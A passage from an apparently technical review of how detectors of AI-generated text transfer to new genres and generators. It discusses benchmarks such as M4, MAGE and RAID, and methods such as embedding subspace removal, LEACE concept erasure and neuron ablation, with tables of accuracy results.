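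Some newer methods do better than ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 86.4% on PACS for SAGM and 83.8% for ordinary training. *DGSAM* (2025) reports 50.0% for SWAD and 46.1% for ordinary training on wildlife photos from unfamiliar locations. Both methods favor networks whose training error stays low when their weights change slightly, rather than making domains look alike.

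*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests why added penalties often help less than expected. Training has to balance the penalty against the error on the source domain, and a higher source error can carry over to the target. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the source error.

### Does this hold for text?

There is less evidence on text, but it mostly agrees. *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) added gradient reversal to BERT and trained it to tell positive from negative product reviews, holding out one of four product categories at a time. Accuracy was 91.0% without gradient reversal and 90.6% or 90.8% with it, depending on the layer. On rumors in tweets, F1 fell from 63.3 to 62.5 or 62.8. Gradient reversal brought no improvement even though the adversarial versions had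 access to the unlabelled target texts. A difference in class shares can't explain this for the reviews, because they were evenly balanced.

Domain-adversarial training helped some earlier text classifiers. In *Low-Resource Text Classification using Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2018), it kept complex networks from overfitting the source domain. Pretraining may have removed much of that benefit. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) that models like BERT lose much less accuracy on new kinds of text than older networks do, so adaptation has less accuracy to recover.

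Unlabelled text has also been of limited use. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight realistic data sets and found clear improvements on only two, both of images. The successful methods relied heavily on altered copies of the images, and comparable techniques for text are less developed. Further pretraining on unlabelled text did not help on online comments or product reviews.

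Detectors also start from pretrained encoders, but ConDA's weak source-only baselines show that they have more room for improvement than Wright and Augenstein's review classifier. The MMD's effect on ConDA's AUROC was too large to attribute easily to tuning. EAGLE's advantage over pooled training was much smaller, and a better-tuned pooled detector might well close it.

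## Benchmarks that change both topic and generator

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested ConDA and EAGLE almost entirely on news, so their results give little idea of how well either method would work on recipes or peer reviews. M4, MAGE and RAID are larger and cover several genres and generators, but the papers introducing them mostly tested detectors without domain adaptation. With a new generator, detectors mainly missed machine-generated texts. With a new genre, they could also flag most human-written texts as machine-generated.

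### M4: changing one thing at a time

In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected about 148,000 texts in seven languages. The English part covers Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews of research papers. The six generators include ChatGPT, OpenAI's davinci-003 and BLOOMz, an open multilingual model. A typical training set combined 2,000 human texts from one genre with 2,000 machine texts from the same genre and a single generator.

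The team first trained detectors on one genre and tested them on the others, using the same generator throughout. They then kept the genre the same and changed the generator. In a third group of tests, they changed the language and sometimes the generator too.

On the genre it was trained on, RoBERTa averaged 97% accuracy for ChatGPT's texts and 98% for davinci-003's. On the other four genres, it averaged 73% for ChatGPT and 57% for davinci-003. The size of the drop depended heavily on the training genre. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on the four other genres, calculated from the published results of five detectors: RoBERTa, ELECTRA (another pretrained encoder) and three simpler classifiers.

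| Training genre | Machine texts by ChatGPT | Machine texts by davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers | 82 | 72 |
| Wikipedia | 77 | 68 |
| WikiHow | 74 | 68 |
| arXiv abstracts | 78 | 55 |
| Peer reviews | 73 | 57 |

Training on Reddit answers transferred best for both generators, perhaps because the answers came from three different forums and the prompts asked for several tones. Abstracts did badly only with davinci-003 and were the second-best training genre with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues nevertheless name abstracts and peer reviews as the worst training genres, which they attribute to the specialized style of academic writing.

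The paper also concludes that detectors outside their training domain tend to mistake machine text for human. In an extreme case, RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles caught only 0.2% of the machine-written WikiHow guides. But RoBERTa trained on davinci-003's abstracts made the opposite mistake. It caught every machine-written Wikipedia article but also flagged 89% of the human ones.

In one transfer, RoBERTa did worse than chance. After training on WikiHow, it flagged 8% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles as machine-generated and 71% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 18%. The features that separated the two classes in WikiHow guides indicated the opposite class in Wikipedia, as text length did in the earlier example of reversed labels.

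RoBERTa seemed to handle new generators much better than ELECTRA. Its average accuracy on generators absent from training was 95% for abstracts and 99% for Wikipedia, compared with 72% and 64% for ELECTRA. A likely reason, at least for the abstracts, is the double space that Voznyuk and Grabovoy later found in every human abstract. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves repeated spaces, but ELECTRA's discards them.

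The transfers from BLOOMz fit this explanation, because its text is very different from that of the other generators. After training on BLOOMz abstracts, ELECTRA was at chance on ChatGPT abstracts (49.9%), but RoBERTa was 99.3% accurate. RoBERTa had probably learned to recognize the human abstracts, which were the same in both tests.

For the language tests, Wang and colleagues used XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. When trained on English text from ChatGPT, it was 96.5% accurate on Arabic Wikipedia but 57.7% on Urdu news. Training on all seven languages raised accuracy to at least 95% on every language except Bulgarian (83%). Testing that detector on text from davinci-003 instead of ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 1 to 9 points, depending on the language.

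The team later extended M4 for a competition, SemEval-2024 Task 8, whose organizers kept some domains and generators out of the training data. Researchers still use the task's data to test transfer.

### MAGE: good ranking, wrong threshold

*MAGE* (2023) combines ten sets of human texts, from Yelp reviews to scientific abstracts, with the output of 27 generators from seven families, so the training data can cover many genres and generators at once. The benchmark has eight test settings, called testbeds. The strongest detector was a fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents. The table gives the percentage of human texts and the percentage of machine texts that it classified correctly.

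| Test setting | Human texts passed | Machine texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One genre, one generator | 97 | 96 | 0.99 |
| All genres, one generator family | 95 | 97 | 0.99 |
| One genre, all generators | 90 | 97 | 0.99 |
| All genres, all generators | 83 | 98 | 0.99 |
| New generator family | 83 | 90 | 0.95 |
| New genre | 38 | 99 | 0.93 |
| New genres, written by GPT-4 | 53 | 99 | 0.94 |
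| The same texts, plus paraphrases | 52 | 82 | 0.75 |

To test on new families and new genres, the researchers left out one family or genre at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the results. The detection rate fell from 98% for the detector trained on everything to 90% on a new family, while results on human texts did not change, as expected when only the machine texts change. On a new genre, the detector still caught nearly all the machine texts but wrongly flagged 62% of the human ones.

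The AUROC of 0.93 shows that most of the lost accuracy was due to the threshold. The researchers corrected it using 0.1% of the data from the held-out genres, only four texts in one case. They averaged the ten detectors' thresholds and applied the average to every genre. The detector then correctly classified 83% of human texts and 80% of machine texts, raising balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 81.8%. This recovered about 60% of the loss relative to the detector trained on all genres. The same correction gained only one point with new generator families.

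A single threshold helped across ten genres, so unfamiliar human texts must usually have scored too high. *MAGE* traces this to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Longformer tended to flag predictable texts, and some genres, such as five-sentence stories and short news items, are predictable even when people write them. The training data probably contributed too, because it contains many machine counterparts for each human text. The share of familiar human texts that Longformer classified as human had already fallen from 97% to 83% as the training data became more varied.

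A benchmark can hide this problem. *C-HAT-Bench*, a Chinese collection, has separate tests for changes of genre, generator and writing task, but it sets the threshold for each test using that test's own labelled texts. The resulting accuracy is what a detector could achieve with an ideal threshold, which a developer without target labels would not have.

### RAID and detectors trained on one generator

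For RAID, Dugan and colleagues took about 2,000 human texts from each of eight genres and used 11 generators to produce counterparts. They varied the decoding settings and made altered copies of the texts, with changes such as misspellings and look-alike letters. They tested 12 existing detectors and did not train their own.

The training data for one RoBERTa detector covered many subjects, but GPT-2 was the only generator. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 95.9% of GPT-2's output in each of five genres. On ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mistral, it caught more than 60% in only four of the 15 combinations of genre and generator.

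A new genre could reduce detection just as much. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, identified at least 96.9% of ChatGPT's texts in four genres but only 0.4% of its movie reviews.

These scores come from detectors dating from 2019 to early 2024, so they are not a reliable guide to current products. Dugan and colleagues also warned that a public benchmark for unfamiliar text would lose its value because developers would tune their detectors to its genres, generators and alterations.

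### What broad labelled data can do

In 2025, Dugan and colleagues used RAID for the competition in which the domain-adversarial detector came last. They wanted to know whether one detector could learn many genres and generators at once, so the test used new texts from the same genres and generators as the training set. The training set had 13,371 human texts and about 34 machine texts for each, before any alterations. The test set had 200 human texts per genre, with their machine counterparts.

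The table gives the share of unaltered machine texts that selected detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Training data | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leidos: small RoBERTa with class weights | RAID | 99.4 |
| Pangram: large language model | Its own varied collection, plus the RAID texts it found hardest | 99.3 |
| USTC-BUPT: large RoBERTa | RAID, cut to two machine texts per human text | 98.1 |
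| LuxVeri: two RoBERTa models combined | Part of RAID | 82.6 |
| Binoculars | No labelled texts | 79.0 |
| MOSAIC: four language models combined | No labelled texts | 75.2 |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | Labelled texts from elsewhere | 57.1 |
| USTC-BUPT's second entry: base-size RoBERTa | Part of RAID | 30.8 |

The best entries were about 20 points ahead of the best detector that had not trained on RAID. Leidos did this with a distilled RoBERTa, which is smaller than the models in ConDA and EAGLE. Training on RAID did not guarantee success, though, as USTC-BUPT's second entry shows. The amount of data may have mattered. According to *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025), that team used only about 10% of what was available. With the altered texts included, Leidos and Pangram both caught 97.7%.

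The competition was easier than real use, partly because the organizers set a separate threshold for each detector in each genre, using human texts from that genre. A detector that gave all recipes high scores would not have been penalized, whereas the same fault badly hurt Longformer's results on MAGE. RADAR had a different problem with reviews. It caught only 6.3% of the machine-generated ones even with a threshold set for that genre, so its scores must have separated them poorly from human reviews.

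RAID also contains superficial clues. ChatGPT's recipes have numbered steps, for example, while the human recipes are in paragraphs. When the organizers removed the most obvious clues and retrained a RoBERTa detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They don't yet know how much these clues helped the winners.

Dugan and colleagues stress that their results don't show generalization to unseen models, but argue that the results still matter in practice because most machine text probably comes from a few popular models and the greatest risks are in a few genres, such as essays and news. If so, a company could collect labelled text from each important model and retrain when a new one appears. That would remove much of the need for methods like ConDA, except for private models and the period before retraining.

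A broad training set helps a detector with unseen text, but it still does substantially worse there than on familiar text. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) added newer models to MAGE, bringing it to 30 generators in ten genres, and retrained Longformer on the expanded set. They then tested it on four new genres, with machine text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AUROC was 0.985 on familiar genres and generators and 0.892 on the new ones. Balanced accuracy fell further, from 91% to 72%, so the threshold was again wrong for the new text.

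New genres are harder to cover than new generators because they also require new human texts. A few such texts may be enough to correct the threshold, but not to close the gap in AUROC.

*C-ReD* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, tests new generators and new genres separately. One experiment trains detectors on seven generators in all genres and tests them on two others, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another keeps the generator fixed, trains detectors on one genre and tests them on all five.

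### Can changes in style predict transfer?

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for text features that stop being useful for detection in a new domain, since knowing them would let developers predict where a detector will fail. They studied abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, using seven generators and six ways of prompting them to produce 504,000 machine texts alongside 12,000 human ones. They asked the generators to match the length of the human texts, and removed headings, lists and stock phrases such as "Certainly!".

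For each of the 168 combinations of genre, generator and prompt, they fine-tuned one detector based on XLM-R and one based on DeBERTa. Accuracy was close to perfect when all three were the same in training and testing. Prompts that contained three human examples were the hardest to transfer to or from, with accuracies of 80% to 89%. Detectors trained on text from the Qwen and Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. The lowest accuracy was 57%, for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

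The team then measured 80 features, such as the share of verbs in the passive voice. For a feature $f$, they defined the shift between training and test as

$$\Delta_f=\left(f_{\text{human}}^{\text{train}}-f_{\text{AI}}^{\text{train}}\right)-\left(f_{\text{human}}^{\text{test}}-f_{\text{AI}}^{\text{test}}\right)$$

A feature's shift is the difference between its human-machine gap in the training texts and the same gap in the test texts. If human abstracts contain 5 points more passive voice than machine ones, but human reviews only 1 point more, the shift from abstracts to reviews is 4 points. Xia and colleagues correlated these shifts with accuracy, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The table gives the strongest correlation for each kind of change, and how many of the 80 features tested remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

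| What changed | XLM-R: strongest | XLM-R: significant | DeBERTa: strongest | DeBERTa: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.12 (present tense) | 3 | 0.11 (passive voice) | 2 |
| Generator | 0.39 (the pronoun "it") | 28 | 0.42 (past tense) | 15 |
| Genre | 0.29 (passive voice) | 0 | 0.30 (passive voice) | 0 |

The strongest of these correlations, 0.42, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Some correlations within a single genre and generator were above 0.7, but each of those is the largest of 80 correlations over 36 pairs of prompts, so some of them could be high by chance alone.

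Sample size is a simpler explanation for the zeros for genre than Xia and colleagues' interpretation that many differences act together. There were 1,008 pairs of training and test sets for prompts but only 112 for genres, so a correlation of 0.11 could pass the correction for prompts while one of 0.30 failed it for genres.

A more serious limitation is that the formula keeps the sign of the shift. In the example above, the shift from reviews back to abstracts is −4. Suppose a detector is 70% accurate in both directions and 99% accurate when the genre stays the same. Every loss then coincides with a shift in passive voice, yet the correlation is zero because the +4 and the −4 cancel. The method can only detect features that make transfer worse in one direction than in the other. The absolute size of the shift would be a better test, and might show that these features predict transfer much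 better than the published figures suggest.

El Attar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing features and measuring the effect on a detector. They trained a linear classifier with 284 countable features on their extended version of MAGE. On the new genres written by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the classifier's AUROC was 0.883, almost as good as Longformer's 0.892. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, nine points higher than Longformer's, so its threshold transferred better.

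The classifier's average macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.80 when the test genre was missing from training, but its score dropped by 23 points on five-sentence stories and rose by one point on scientific writing. Leaving out a family of generators lowered the average from 0.74 to 0.62. The score fell by 35 points on text from EleutherAI's open models but rose by more than five points on text from OpenAI's models.

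Lexical richness, which measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, was the only feature group that helped consistently. Removing its three features lowered macro-F1 by between 2 and 28 points for every held-out genre, and by between 3 and 18 for every held-out generator family. On the new genres written by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a classifier using only those three features scored 0.89, compared with 0.81 using all 284. The classifier had evidently learned patterns from the other features that did not carry over to the new texts. A developer could have chosen lexical richness without seeing those texts, since it was also by far the most useful group on familiar ones.

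M4's human texts likewise have a larger vocabulary than those of any one generator. But some measures of richness, such as the ratio of different words to total words, fall as a text gets longer and words repeat. Xia and colleagues averaged this ratio over short stretches of text, which largely removes the effect of length. The averaged ratio was among the three features most strongly related to how well their DeBERTa detectors transferred between generators when they correlated ranks instead of raw values. Differences in vocabulary therefore seem to matter even apart from length.

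## Removing harmful directions from the embedding: residual subspaces

El Attar and colleagues' linear classifier scored higher on new genres with three features than with all 284, because many of the others misled it. A RoBERTa-based detector uses the 768 entries of an embedding instead of countable features, but some of those entries may mislead it in the same way. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) tried to delete the harmful parts of the embedding and train a classifier on the rest, which they call a residual subspace. This method leaves the encoder unchanged, whereas EAGLE's gradient reversal retrains it to hide unwanted information.

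Most deletions from RoBERTa's embedding raised average accuracy on unfamiliar text by about three points at most. BERT gained up to 14 points, but only when the deletions were chosen using texts from genres that were also in the test.

### An idea from recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The method grew out of research on a different task, in which a classifier must notice that an input belongs to none of the classes it knows. A common score for this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average relative to the normal spread in each direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies the directions. The first component is the direction in which the training data vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If $y_i$ is the embedding's deviation along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$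 is the variance there, the squared distance is

$$\Delta^2=\sum_i\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Because of the division by $\lambda_i$, even a small deviation counts for a lot in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a network that sorts photos into ten classes and represents each photo by 512 numbers. A classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But those 503 components distinguished photos of the ten classes from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.939 for all 512 and 0.881 for the first nine.

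Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, found something similar in text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize 150 kinds of request to a dialogue system. Unfamiliar requests stood out in the components after roughly the 150th. The effect did not appear in an older type of network or in RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

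Kuznetsov and colleagues reasoned that topic and style account for most of the variation among natural texts, so signs of authorship that hold everywhere should lie in the remaining variation. The earlier results support this only weakly. They show that low-variance directions help identify unfamiliar inputs, but a detector has to label inputs correctly, and in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network those directions were nearly useless for labelling. Kuznetsov and colleagues also kept their encoders frozen, and Podolskiy and colleagues saw no effect without fine-tuning.

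### Choosing what to drop

An embedding $z$ is a weighted sum of basis vectors $c_i$. After sorting these into a set $G$ to keep and a set $B$ to drop, the classifier sees only

$$z'=\sum_{i\in G}\alpha_i c_i$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the original weights. Kuznetsov and colleagues tried several ways of dividing up the embedding.

One approach drops the principal components with the highest or the lowest variance. If a residual subspace is one in which natural texts vary little, PCA is the best way to find it, because no other subspace of the same dimension has less variance than the one spanned by the lowest-variance components.

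They also removed individual coordinates of the embedding. A greedy search trains one classifier per coordinate on one genre, leaving that coordinate out, and tests each classifier on another genre. It permanently removes the coordinate whose absence helps most, or hurts least, and repeats the process until one coordinate remains. The coordinates that had been removed when test performance was best form a list. A second search with the genres swapped produces another list, and the final detector drops the coordinates that appear on both. For 768 coordinates, each search trains about 295,000 classifiers.

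The embedding can be divided by attention head, in a way that depends on the text. Each of RoBERTa's 12 layers has 12 heads, which pass information between tokens. Apart from some rescaling, the final embedding is the sum of the input vectors, the outputs of the 144 heads and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks between them. Setting a head's output to zero removes its term from the sum. It also changes the input to every later layer, but Kuznetsov and colleagues cite evidence that this indirect effect is small. They removed all the heads in one layer at a time, and in a separate experiment chose individual heads to remove.

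### Concept erasure with LEACE

The last approach starts from a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, and deletes the directions that reveal it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at a property exactly when all its classes have the same mean embedding. (This is for cross-entropy and other convex losses.) Their method makes the means equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible on average:

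$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

The formula first subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ from the embedding $x$. The matrix $W$ then whitens the centered embedding, rescaling the space so that the data vary equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the part in the directions where the class means differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding that reveals the property, which LEACE subtracts from $x$.

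With two classes there is only one direction to remove. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Suppose four sentences have these two-dimensional embeddings:

| Tense | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (8, 0) | (10, 2) |
| Present | (0, 2) | (2, 4) |
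| Past | (12, 4) | (10, 2) |
| Past | (4, 6) | (2, 4) |

The class means are (4, 1) and (8, 5), so $\delta$ is (4, 4) and $\mu$ is (6, 3). The two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 20 and 5. For the first sentence, $x-\mu$ is (2, −3). The numerator is 4·2/20 − 4·3/5 = −2 and the denominator is 16/20 + 16/5 = 4, so the formula subtracts −0.5$\delta$, which moves the sentence by (2, 2). Both class means end up at (6, 3). A projection at right angles to $\delta$ would also make the means equal, but the average squared distance moved would be 12.5 instead of 8.

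Here the two tenses end up with identical embeddings, but LEACE guarantees only that their mean embeddings are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank classes with equal means better than chance. If every present-tense sentence scores 0 and the past-tense ones score −3, 1, 1 and 1, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. A nonlinear classifier might recover still more information about tense.

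Kuznetsov and colleagues erased ten properties using sentences from a standard set of probing tasks, which test what information about a sentence can be recovered from its embedding. They then applied the same erasure to the texts used for detection. The guarantee holds only for data like those sentences, so traces of a property could survive in a long article. One task is to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. The class means for this task could differ in all 768 directions, in which case exact erasure would turn every embedding into the same vector. Detection still worked after the erasure, so the software presumably removed only the main directions.

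### Small average gains on RoBERTa

The detector in these experiments is a logistic regression on the average of RoBERTa's last-layer token vectors. Kuznetsov and colleagues replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces so that the detector could not use the double spaces in the human arXiv abstracts.

They used two collections. The first consists of five genres and five generators from the SemEval data, which extend M4. They trained on one genre with all generators pooled and tested on the other genres, then trained on one generator with all genres pooled and tested on the other generators. The second collection, GPT-3D, has text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange, with machine versions by davinci-003 and GPT-4o. It allows tests in which the genre and the generator both change. The table gives balanced accuracy (%).

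| Removed from RoBERTa | SemEval, new genre | SemEval, new generator | GPT-3D, new genre | GPT-3D, new generator | GPT-3D, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| First-layer heads | 76.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Fourth-layer heads | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Top-level syntax | 75.1 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 73.9 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
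| Selected coordinates | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Selected heads | 74.3 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 79.2 |

Removing the first layer's heads gave the best result on new SemEval genres, but the effect on individual genre pairs ranged from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 18.9. Removing the fourth layer's heads was safer, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 8.4, and it also helped with new generators. A developer without labelled target texts would not know which layer's heads to remove. Averaged over all 12 layers, the gain on new genres was only 0.7 points.

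The SemEval averages also seem to include tests on the genre or generator the detector was trained on. A breakdown in the same paper without those tests averages 66.4% for new genres and 78.8% for new generators. Adding scores of about 99% for the familiar texts gives the published averages of 73.0% and 82.8%. If so, the gain from removing the first layer's heads is slightly larger than the difference between the published averages. The midpoint of the confidence interval for that gain (0.8 to 6.7 points) is 3.7, which is consistent with this explanation. But the improved detector would still be right only about 70% of the time on a new genre.

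The gain was much larger on a small sample of text by the earlier GPT-4, where removing the first layer's heads raised accuracy from 64.3% to 80.1% when the genre changed. Removing any other layer's heads also helped, by between 4 and 18 points, so the problem was probably not specific to the first layer. The full detector may have overfitted because there were so few texts. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not see the same effect with GPT-4o.

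GPT-3D also contains a clear case of a feature that reverses between generators. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions a text's token vectors actually fill. It is lower for davinci-003 text than for human text, but higher for GPT-4o text. A detector that learned this difference from one generator would tend to misclassify text from the other.

Removing principal components did not help. Dropping the first one made little difference, and dropping the top quarter worsened results for RoBERTa, BERT and a larger model, Phi-2. Dropping low-variance components did not worsen results, but it did not improve them significantly. The high-variance directions therefore seem to hold information that transfers, contrary to the original idea. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that their data sets were too small for PCA to capture how texts vary. The frozen encoders may be another reason, given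 what Podolskiy and colleagues found.

### BERT and the larger decoders

The next table gives balanced accuracy (%) on GPT-3D when the genre and the generator both change. Phi-2 and MiniCPM are decoders, models that read text from left to right and can generate it. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and MiniCPM about one billion, while BERT has 110 million.

| Removed | RoBERTa | BERT | Phi-2 | MiniCPM |
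|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1 | 71.1 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| First-layer heads | 72.9 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 56.3 |
| Top-level syntax | 73.1 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 80.2 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 72.0 | 71.8 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| Selected coordinates | 72.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 | not tested |

Selecting coordinates raised BERT from 71.1% to 85.2%, by far the largest gain in the table. RoBERTa showed no comparable gain, although the two encoders have nearly the same design. Removing the first layer's heads helped RoBERTa but made BERT worse. These results give no sign that one method suits every encoder.

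Phi-2 scored higher with its full embedding than BERT did after parts of its embedding were removed, and removing parts of Phi-2's embedding raised its score by at most half a point. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this difference to the geometry of decoder embeddings, which they think results from processing text in one direction. But both decoders are much larger than both encoders, so size could explain the difference equally well. For a developer who can run it, switching to Phi-2 looks like a simpler way to get the same improvement.

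### How much the selection had already seen

The search for coordinates used the Reddit and Wikipedia texts in GPT-3D, which are two of the three genres in the evaluation. It trained hundreds of thousands of classifiers and kept whatever worked best on Wikipedia, so good results there are expected. BERT's 14-point gain is therefore not a fair estimate of the gain on an unseen genre. Stripping unusual symbols from the texts also significantly changed how the search went.

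The selected heads, which raised RoBERTa from 70.1% to 79.2%, had an even greater advantage because Kuznetsov and colleagues chose them using validation texts from every genre and generator in GPT-3D. A developer with labelled texts like these could train on them instead. The researchers acknowledge the difference and name erasing top-level syntax as the best method without such data.

Applying the same selections to SemEval is a better test. With a classifier trained on SemEval, the heads chosen on GPT-3D raised accuracy on new genres from 73.0% to 74.3% but lowered it on new generators from 82.8% to 80.0%. The chosen coordinates raised accuracy on new genres to 74.5% (confidence interval for the gain: −0.8 to 5.8 points). When the classifier was trained on GPT-3D instead, so that only the test data came from SemEval, neither selection improved accuracy. The full embedding scored 76.4% across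 SemEval's genres, the selected heads 75.6% and the selected coordinates 75.4%.

Removing a layer or erasing a concept doesn't depend on target texts in this way, except that someone has to pick the layer or the concept. Combining methods gave no further improvement. On BERT, removing two layers together was clearly worse than removing either one alone.

### Syntax, word content and errors

The concept erasures also suggest which properties mislead a detector. The table shows RoBERTa's balanced accuracy (%) on SemEval after erasing each of eight of the ten properties, along with the largest changes, in points, for any single pair of genres. Erasing the other two, the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, had almost no effect.

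| Erased | New genre | Largest gain | Largest loss | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | | | 82.8 |
| Top-level syntax | 75.1 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 83.1 |
| Word content | 74.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 83.0 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 73.9 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Sentence length | 73.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 82.6 |
| Tense | 72.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 82.8 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 73.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 82.2 |
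| One word replaced by a wrong one | 72.9 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 82.1 |
| Two clauses swapped | 72.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 82.1 |

Erasing top-level syntax (the main building blocks of a sentence) helped most and rarely did much harm. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that a detector should ignore sentence structure, because the way it differs between human and machine text depends on the genre and the generator.

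Removing word content has a similar but less reliable effect. Word choice depends heavily on the subject, so it makes sense that a detector usually does better without this information. The large loss came when a detector trained on WikiHow was tested on arXiv abstracts, perhaps because lists and step-by-step structure give the two genres some shared vocabulary.

The last three rows cover probing tasks that test whether a sentence has been scrambled. Erasing the information these tasks test for made detection on new generators worse by at most 0.7 points. Kuznetsov and colleagues call the ability to recognize grammatically correct sentences "crucial" for robust detection, but so small a loss is weak support for that claim.

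They also ran the probing tasks on BERT's embedding after the coordinate search, to see what it had lost. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 44.1% on sentence length, from 60.7% to 36.7% on top-level syntax and from 24.5% to 8.4% on word content. It fell less on swapped neighbouring words, from 86.9% to 78.3%. This pattern broadly agrees with the erasure results. But accuracy fell on all ten tasks, as it might after deleting any large set of coordinates, and the paper doesn't compare these results with deleting a random set of the same size. Removing the first layer's heads changed accuracy little on most of the tasks and raised it to 30.2% on word content.

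LEACE can erase genre directly, without anyone guessing which linguistic properties go with it, but it could miss the most harmful features. Suppose a feature has the value 0 for human and 2 for machine texts on Wikipedia, but 2 for human and 0 for machine texts on Reddit. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, both genres have a mean of 1, so LEACE leaves the feature in place, and a detector trained on Wikipedia gets every Reddit text wrong. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall erasure from erasure within each class, which would detect the reversal. It also discusses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the embedding and the label being predicted. That should reduce the risk of deleting evidence of authorship along with the unwanted property.

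### Switching off topic neurons

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, looked for harmful units inside a fine-tuned detector, where they could define "harmful" more precisely. They trained BERT on student essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. For each topic, they collected typical keywords and measured how strongly each of the 36,864 hidden units in BERT's feed-forward blocks responded to them. They set a unit's output to zero if it responded to topic words in both human and machine essays, because such a unit probably tracks the topic rather than the author.

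Switching off about 20 units raised accuracy on five test sets by 1.7 to 6.9 points, while switching off random units barely changed it. The paper is inconsistent about which test set gained the most. Most of these topic units were in the early layers, while the units most important for detection were almost all near the end of the network. With a different way of scoring units, Borile and Abrate could remove about 30% of the units and still gain up to six points.

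Unlike the coordinate search, the ranking needs no target texts. The developer still has to decide how many units to switch off, and the published gains come from curves of test-set accuracy. The method also fails when topic and authorship overlap in the training data. In one experiment, Borile and Abrate trained on topic groups that almost perfectly separated human from machine essays. Switching off the topic units then lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.2 points, because those units also detected machine text.

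### Detection neurons in frozen BERT

Deleting a few directions works only if the unwanted information is not stored elsewhere. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, provide evidence on this from the RAID dataset. (They describe Kuznetsov and colleagues' models as fine-tuned, but both studies used frozen encoders.) They took the vector at BERT's opening [CLS] token from all 12 layers, which gives 9,216 numbers per text, and called each number a neuron. For each of six generators, they then trained a logistic regression 15 times, using a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero.

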